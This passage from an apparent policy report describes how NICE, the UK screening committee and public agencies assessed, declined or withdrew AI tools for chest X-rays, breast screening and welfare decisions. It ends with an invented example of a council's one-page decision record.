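A rival's release should start a review without deciding its outcome. The developer would have to show that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that people can easily access it, and that the harm would happen even without the developer's own model. A hosted model is weak evidence on the last point, because its owner may discover the problem and withdraw it. Published weights are much stronger evidence, because nobody can recall them. If the developer then relaxes its safeguards, it should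 add the comparison with the rival's model to the original record and set a date to check whether the rival has since tightened its own safeguards.

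## When hospitals and public agencies decline or withdraw an AI system

A hospital considering an AI tool already provides the service the tool would change, so it can run the tool alongside its own staff and compare how much each misses. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such baseline, because customers will use the model for thousands of different jobs. But the hospital usually can't see how the software works, what data the vendor trained it on or what the next update will change, so it has to judge the tool by its results.

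NICE uses early value assessments to judge promising products, including AI tools, that might meet an unmet need in the NHS but still have little evidence behind them. A committee decides whether the NHS can start using a product while more evidence is collected. In 2025, NICE let hospitals do this with four AI tools that look for broken bones on X-rays. It had earlier refused the same permission for software that looks for signs of lung cancer.

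### Software that reads chest X-rays

GPs send many patients for chest X-rays, mostly to rule out lung cancer, and the reports can take a long time to come back. Software that prioritised suspicious images might get some patients a CT scan the same day. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) assessed 14 products that might do this.

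The external assessment group first looked for studies of patients referred by GPs and found none. After widening its search, it found 11 accuracy studies, only one of which clearly concerned such patients. It found no evidence on 10 of the 14 products. All 11 studies were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on old X-rays, and some studies left out poor-quality images.

The type of patient matters because lung cancer is rarer, and often less advanced, among people referred by GPs than among hospital patients. A tool that detects 90% of cancers and clears 90% of people without cancer is correct for half of the patients it flags if 10% of those tested have cancer, but for only about 8% if 1% do. The other flagged patients may have an unnecessary CT scan. Early cancers are also harder to see, so the tool might miss more of them.

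Two studies measured how long it took to read and report an X-ray, and neither suggested that the software made this faster. A clinician still has to read every image, so the software can add a step. The committee also worried that clinicians may look less carefully at an X-ray if they know the software has cleared it.

In its March 2023 draft, NICE stated that the products "should only be used in research". The final version, published that September, begins with the milder "More research is needed", although the committee still concludes further on that the software should not inform patients' care. A hospital manager who read only the first line could miss that conclusion. Hospitals already using the software may continue only alongside a clinician and as part of an evaluation.

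The guidance is most useful for its list of what researchers should find out. They should measure:

- how accurately clinicians detect signs of cancer, and identify normal X-rays, when they use the software
- how it changes clinicians' decisions and the number of CT scans
- how long patients wait for a scan and a diagnosis
- what it costs
- how often it fails or rejects an image
- whether it works for people who are hard to X-ray, such as those with scoliosis, and for groups who could benefit most, such as younger women who don't smoke
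- what patients think of it.

A vendor could design a study from this list. A randomised trial called LungIMPACT was already testing whether the software shortens the time to a CT scan and a diagnosis. The government had also announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics in June 2023, three months before the final guidance, with chest X-rays as one priority. NICE would allow the software only in research, so paying hospitals to adopt it makes sense only if they evaluate it in use and fill the gaps that NICE identified, as they are supposed to.

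The refusal still stood in May 2026. NICE had last reviewed the guidance in February 2025, when it removed a product called Red dot because it was no longer available in the UK. Much of the most relevant evidence is about Red dot, because the only two studies that measured how well any of the products detected lung cancer itself both tested it. NICE has set no date for the next review but will hold one if new evidence is likely to change its recommendations.

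### Breast screening: the evidence in 2021

AI for breast screening has been refused, researched and reconsidered over a longer period. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer. Software might replace one of the two readers, or select which images need both.

*Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021), a review in the BMJ, covered 12 studies of 131,822 women. The three largest comparisons with radiologists involved 79,910 women, of whom 1,878 had cancer. In these comparisons, 34 of the 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together (HealthDay News, 2021).

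By contrast, the AI system outperformed a single radiologist in each of five much smaller studies, which included 1,086 women in total. But the radiologists were reading test images in a laboratory, and Freeman and colleagues rated the studies at high risk of bias. A hospital that saw only a study chosen by the vendor could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

Three more studies used AI to sort the images so that radiologists would not have to read those it classified as low-risk. The systems classified 53%, 45% and 50% of the women as low-risk, along with 10%, 4% and none of the cancers that radiologists had found.

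### The screening committee's refusal

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on screening programmes. It had asked the University of Warwick, where Freeman works, for a review so that it would be ready when somebody proposed using AI. The committee therefore reached a position before it received a formal proposal.

The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence summary on the use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis* (2021) gives the committee's reasons for declining AI. AI might reduce missed cancers, unnecessary recalls and staff workload, or it might increase all three. Its performance varied between settings, there were no good British studies, and nobody knew how well it worked for different ethnic groups. No prospective study had followed women through a screening service that used AI, so it was also unclear how radiologists would behave when they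 saw the software's results.

The committee invited 58 people and organisations to comment on the review and published its answers to the eight that replied. Hologic, which makes screening equipment, warned that a shortage of radiologists meant the NHS could not rely on "business as usual", and wanted AI introduced gradually. Another suggestion was to use AI first to sort the images and later as a second reader. The committee answered that each use has its own difficulties and needs its own evidence. It also explained why a new study that respondents had pointed out would not have changed the conclusion.

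One dispute concerned a problem with almost any test on old data. If the software flags a woman whom the radiologists cleared at the time, researchers can't call her back for a biopsy. They can only check whether she developed cancer later. Some respondents argued that a long enough follow-up solves this. The committee disagreed, because a cancer that appears two years later may not have been there when she had the mammogram. In a study that runs the software on new patients, doctors can immediately examine the women it flags.

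The review suggested that the committee look again in one to three years. The UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (May 2023) announced a study of how medical staff would work with AI and how its use would affect women's health. The committee would now update its position when published research materially changed the evidence "and resources allow". This is a looser commitment than a date, but sponsoring the missing research does more to reopen a decision than waiting for others to do it.

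### A Swedish trial and two British tests

The strongest evidence so far comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each woman's images, and helped them spot suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

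| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers appear after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. They were the trial's main measure because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the radiologists'. Its rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed.

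Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were roughly 82 interval cancers in the trial's AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. On this measure, the trial showed only that AI was not much worse.

The case for AI rests more on the other results. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. This is less of a concern because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are more likely to be harmless.

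British tests have been less consistent. Radiologists at a breast screening unit in Derby compared an AI product with their own readers and found that it recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*. In Scotland, the University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reported the opposite. The two teams ran different experiments, so both may be right, but a hospital should hesitate to rely on a result from a different hospital, product or way of using it.

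### The UK's own trial

The UK is now running a larger trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH). The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three methods:

- Two experts read the images, as now.
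- One expert reads the images, and AI then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
- AI reads the images first. One expert then reads those it rates as low-risk, and two read the rest.

If the software can't read a woman's images, for example because she has breast implants, two experts read them, but the researchers still count her in the AI group. The trial therefore measures the service as women would experience it, including cases where the software fails.

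The researchers also published their success criteria before they recruited anyone. They will treat one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each group, that is 220 more cancers and at most 440 more recalls. The criteria don't settle whether to use AI if it finds the same number of cancers with far less work for radiologists, which is a likely result. It would miss the detection target but might still be worth using. The trial will measure workload and cost, so the NHS should have the evidence to decide, but the NHS has not published a rule for that case.

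In February 2025, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the EDITH trial was expected to start that April with five AI products. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a Xinhua report, says the trial did not begin until November 2026, in Cambridgeshire. The NHS will change its screening only if the evidence shows that AI is as safe and effective as the present method. Until then, the answer from 2021 applies outside research.

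The researchers will analyse the main results when the four-year study ends in July 2029, nearly eight years after the refusal. Complete figures on interval cancers will take until at least late 2031, because British women are usually screened only every three years. About 2.1 million women are screened each year, so if AI finds one more cancer per 1,000, screening without it misses about 2,100 cancers a year that it could have caught. The refusal was right in 2021, because the systems that Freeman and colleagues reviewed would probably have made screening worse. Keeping the refusal in place has done more harm as the software has improved.

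By the time the results arrive, vendors will have replaced the versions that EDITH tested. The researchers plan to develop a way to monitor AI after a national launch, which would help the NHS judge the newer versions without waiting years for another trial.

### Why public agencies cancel automated systems

Welfare offices and police forces seldom have a body like NICE to assess software for them, and many find the faults after they start using it. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They searched news reports and official documents, consulted experts, and studied 12 of the cases in detail.

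Agencies cancelled 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and only three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. Most cancellations had more than one cause.

| Factor in the decision | Cases (out of 61) |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
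| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The agency's concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| The vendor withdrew the system | 3 |

The most common factor was the system's effectiveness, which is also what a pilot is best at testing. An agency can compare a system with what staff already do before relying on it. Skipping this step can do serious harm. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly accused people of owing money to the welfare agency and required them to prove that they did not. It ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

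The number of systems cancelled during development is probably small because the data come from public reports, as in Chappidi and Singh's collection. Redden and colleagues found some good practice. For example, the German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and used the findings when it decided against the system.

Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. They divide the process into six phases, which can repeat: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases describe a campaign in which people have to find a problem and publicise it before the organisation makes a decision.

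Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to pick people for fraud investigations. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet revealed that the model was discriminatory. The data protection authority became involved in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

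### Amsterdam tests its own model

Amsterdam itself found the problem with Smart Check, a model the city developed from 2021 that used 15 pieces of data to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. Officials wanted to prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights, and they followed much of the advice of critics of earlier systems.

Early tests showed bias, so the city revised the model. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes the revised version as promising. It treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age and nationality, and was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation.

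The city then tried the model on real applications, where it showed neither advantage. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some bias remained, including against women. The city judged the model neither fair nor effective and scrapped Smart Check.

This was a success for the pilot, although the city had spent a lot of time and money on the model. If officials had relied on the tests with historical data, they would have had good reason to launch it. The city also kept enough documentation for outsiders to check its work. When journalists made a public records request, the city gave them several versions of the model and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants, according to MIT Technology Review.

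Critics could reply that a fairer test would not have answered the main objection, which is that a city should not use software to decide which poor people to suspect. A pilot can't settle that question, but it can show whether the software does what its supporters promise, and in Amsterdam that was enough to decide whether to use it.

### What public registers record

Someone in another city who wanted to learn from Smart Check might start with its entry in the register, which describes the model's expected advantages and includes a promise that the city will decide "upon completion of the pilot" whether the new method is better. A reader who relied on that text would get a favourable view of a model that failed. Adding two sentences about the result would have made the entry one of the most useful in the register.

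The UK's central government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which dates from 2021. The records cover tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. Each record describes the tool, the process it replaced and the alternatives the department considered, and the department can mark a tool as retired. But departments normally publish a record once a tool is in a pilot or in use. If a department rejects a tool before that, the tool may appear only as an alternative in the record of the one the department chose.

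US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, an agency must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it or get a waiver from its chief AI officer. The officer can grant a waiver if meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's essential work. The agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

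An American agency has to explain in public why it is using an AI system without a safeguard, but it has no similar duty to explain why it stopped using a system. Agencies' AI inventories have a "retired" category, but that label alone doesn't show whether the system was biased, useless or out of date. A tool that an agency tried briefly and turned down may never be listed.

A rejected system can appear in a public register, but usually only if it reached a pilot, and the entry may not say why it was rejected. Redden and colleagues recommend that agencies introducing a system publicly account for how similar ones failed elsewhere. Agencies can't do that if the registers omit those failures. The simplest remedy would be to require agencies to give a reason and a date whenever they mark an entry as retired, and to let them add systems that they tested and rejected.

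### What a small deployer can do in a page

A small council can't run a trial like EDITH or fill in a long form for every product it turns down. It can still compare the product with its own staff and write down what happened. An invented council might publish this:

> On 4 December 2026 Northfield Council decided not to buy ClaimSort 2.3, which picks out housing benefit applications for extra checks, because of its weak performance. The council has not concluded that the product is unlawful or unsafe. For eight weeks the council ran ClaimSort on 400 new applications while staff made their own choices without seeing its results. Staff then checked every application that either had picked. Each had picked 40, and errors turned up in 12 of the staff's picks and 11 of ClaimSort's. Of the 29 applicants ClaimSort picked wrongly, 20 were women, compared with 14 of the 28 whom staff picked wrongly.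 Half of all applicants were women. Staff will continue to spend about six hours a week choosing applications. The council will reconsider by 1 June 2027, or sooner if the vendor can show better results from another council. Priya Nair, head of benefits, made the decision, and her office takes comments on it.

The council could reach this decision without seeing inside the software, but it had to check the applications that only ClaimSort had picked. If it had used old cases, it would have known the truth only about applicants whom staff already suspected. The screening committee found the same problem in studies of old mammograms. Checking a few applications that neither staff nor ClaimSort had picked would also have given the council some idea of what both were missing.

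With numbers this small, the difference between 12 errors and 11 is not meaningful, and the imbalance between women and men could be chance. But the council only has to decide whether the product is worth its price, and a product that performs no better than the staff and may be unfair to women is not. A larger test could change that conclusion, so the note includes the figures.

Some deployers can't run even this test. A small clinic offered chest X-ray software could instead ask the vendor which gaps on NICE's list of missing evidence it has filled since 2023, and file the reply with its decision. That would take an afternoon, and the clinic could ask the same questions when the vendor returns with a new version.

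Whoever writes the page recording the decision should send it to the vendor, which has a strong incentive to point out mistakes, and publish it online under the product's name and version number. The next council offered the same product can then find the page with a search.
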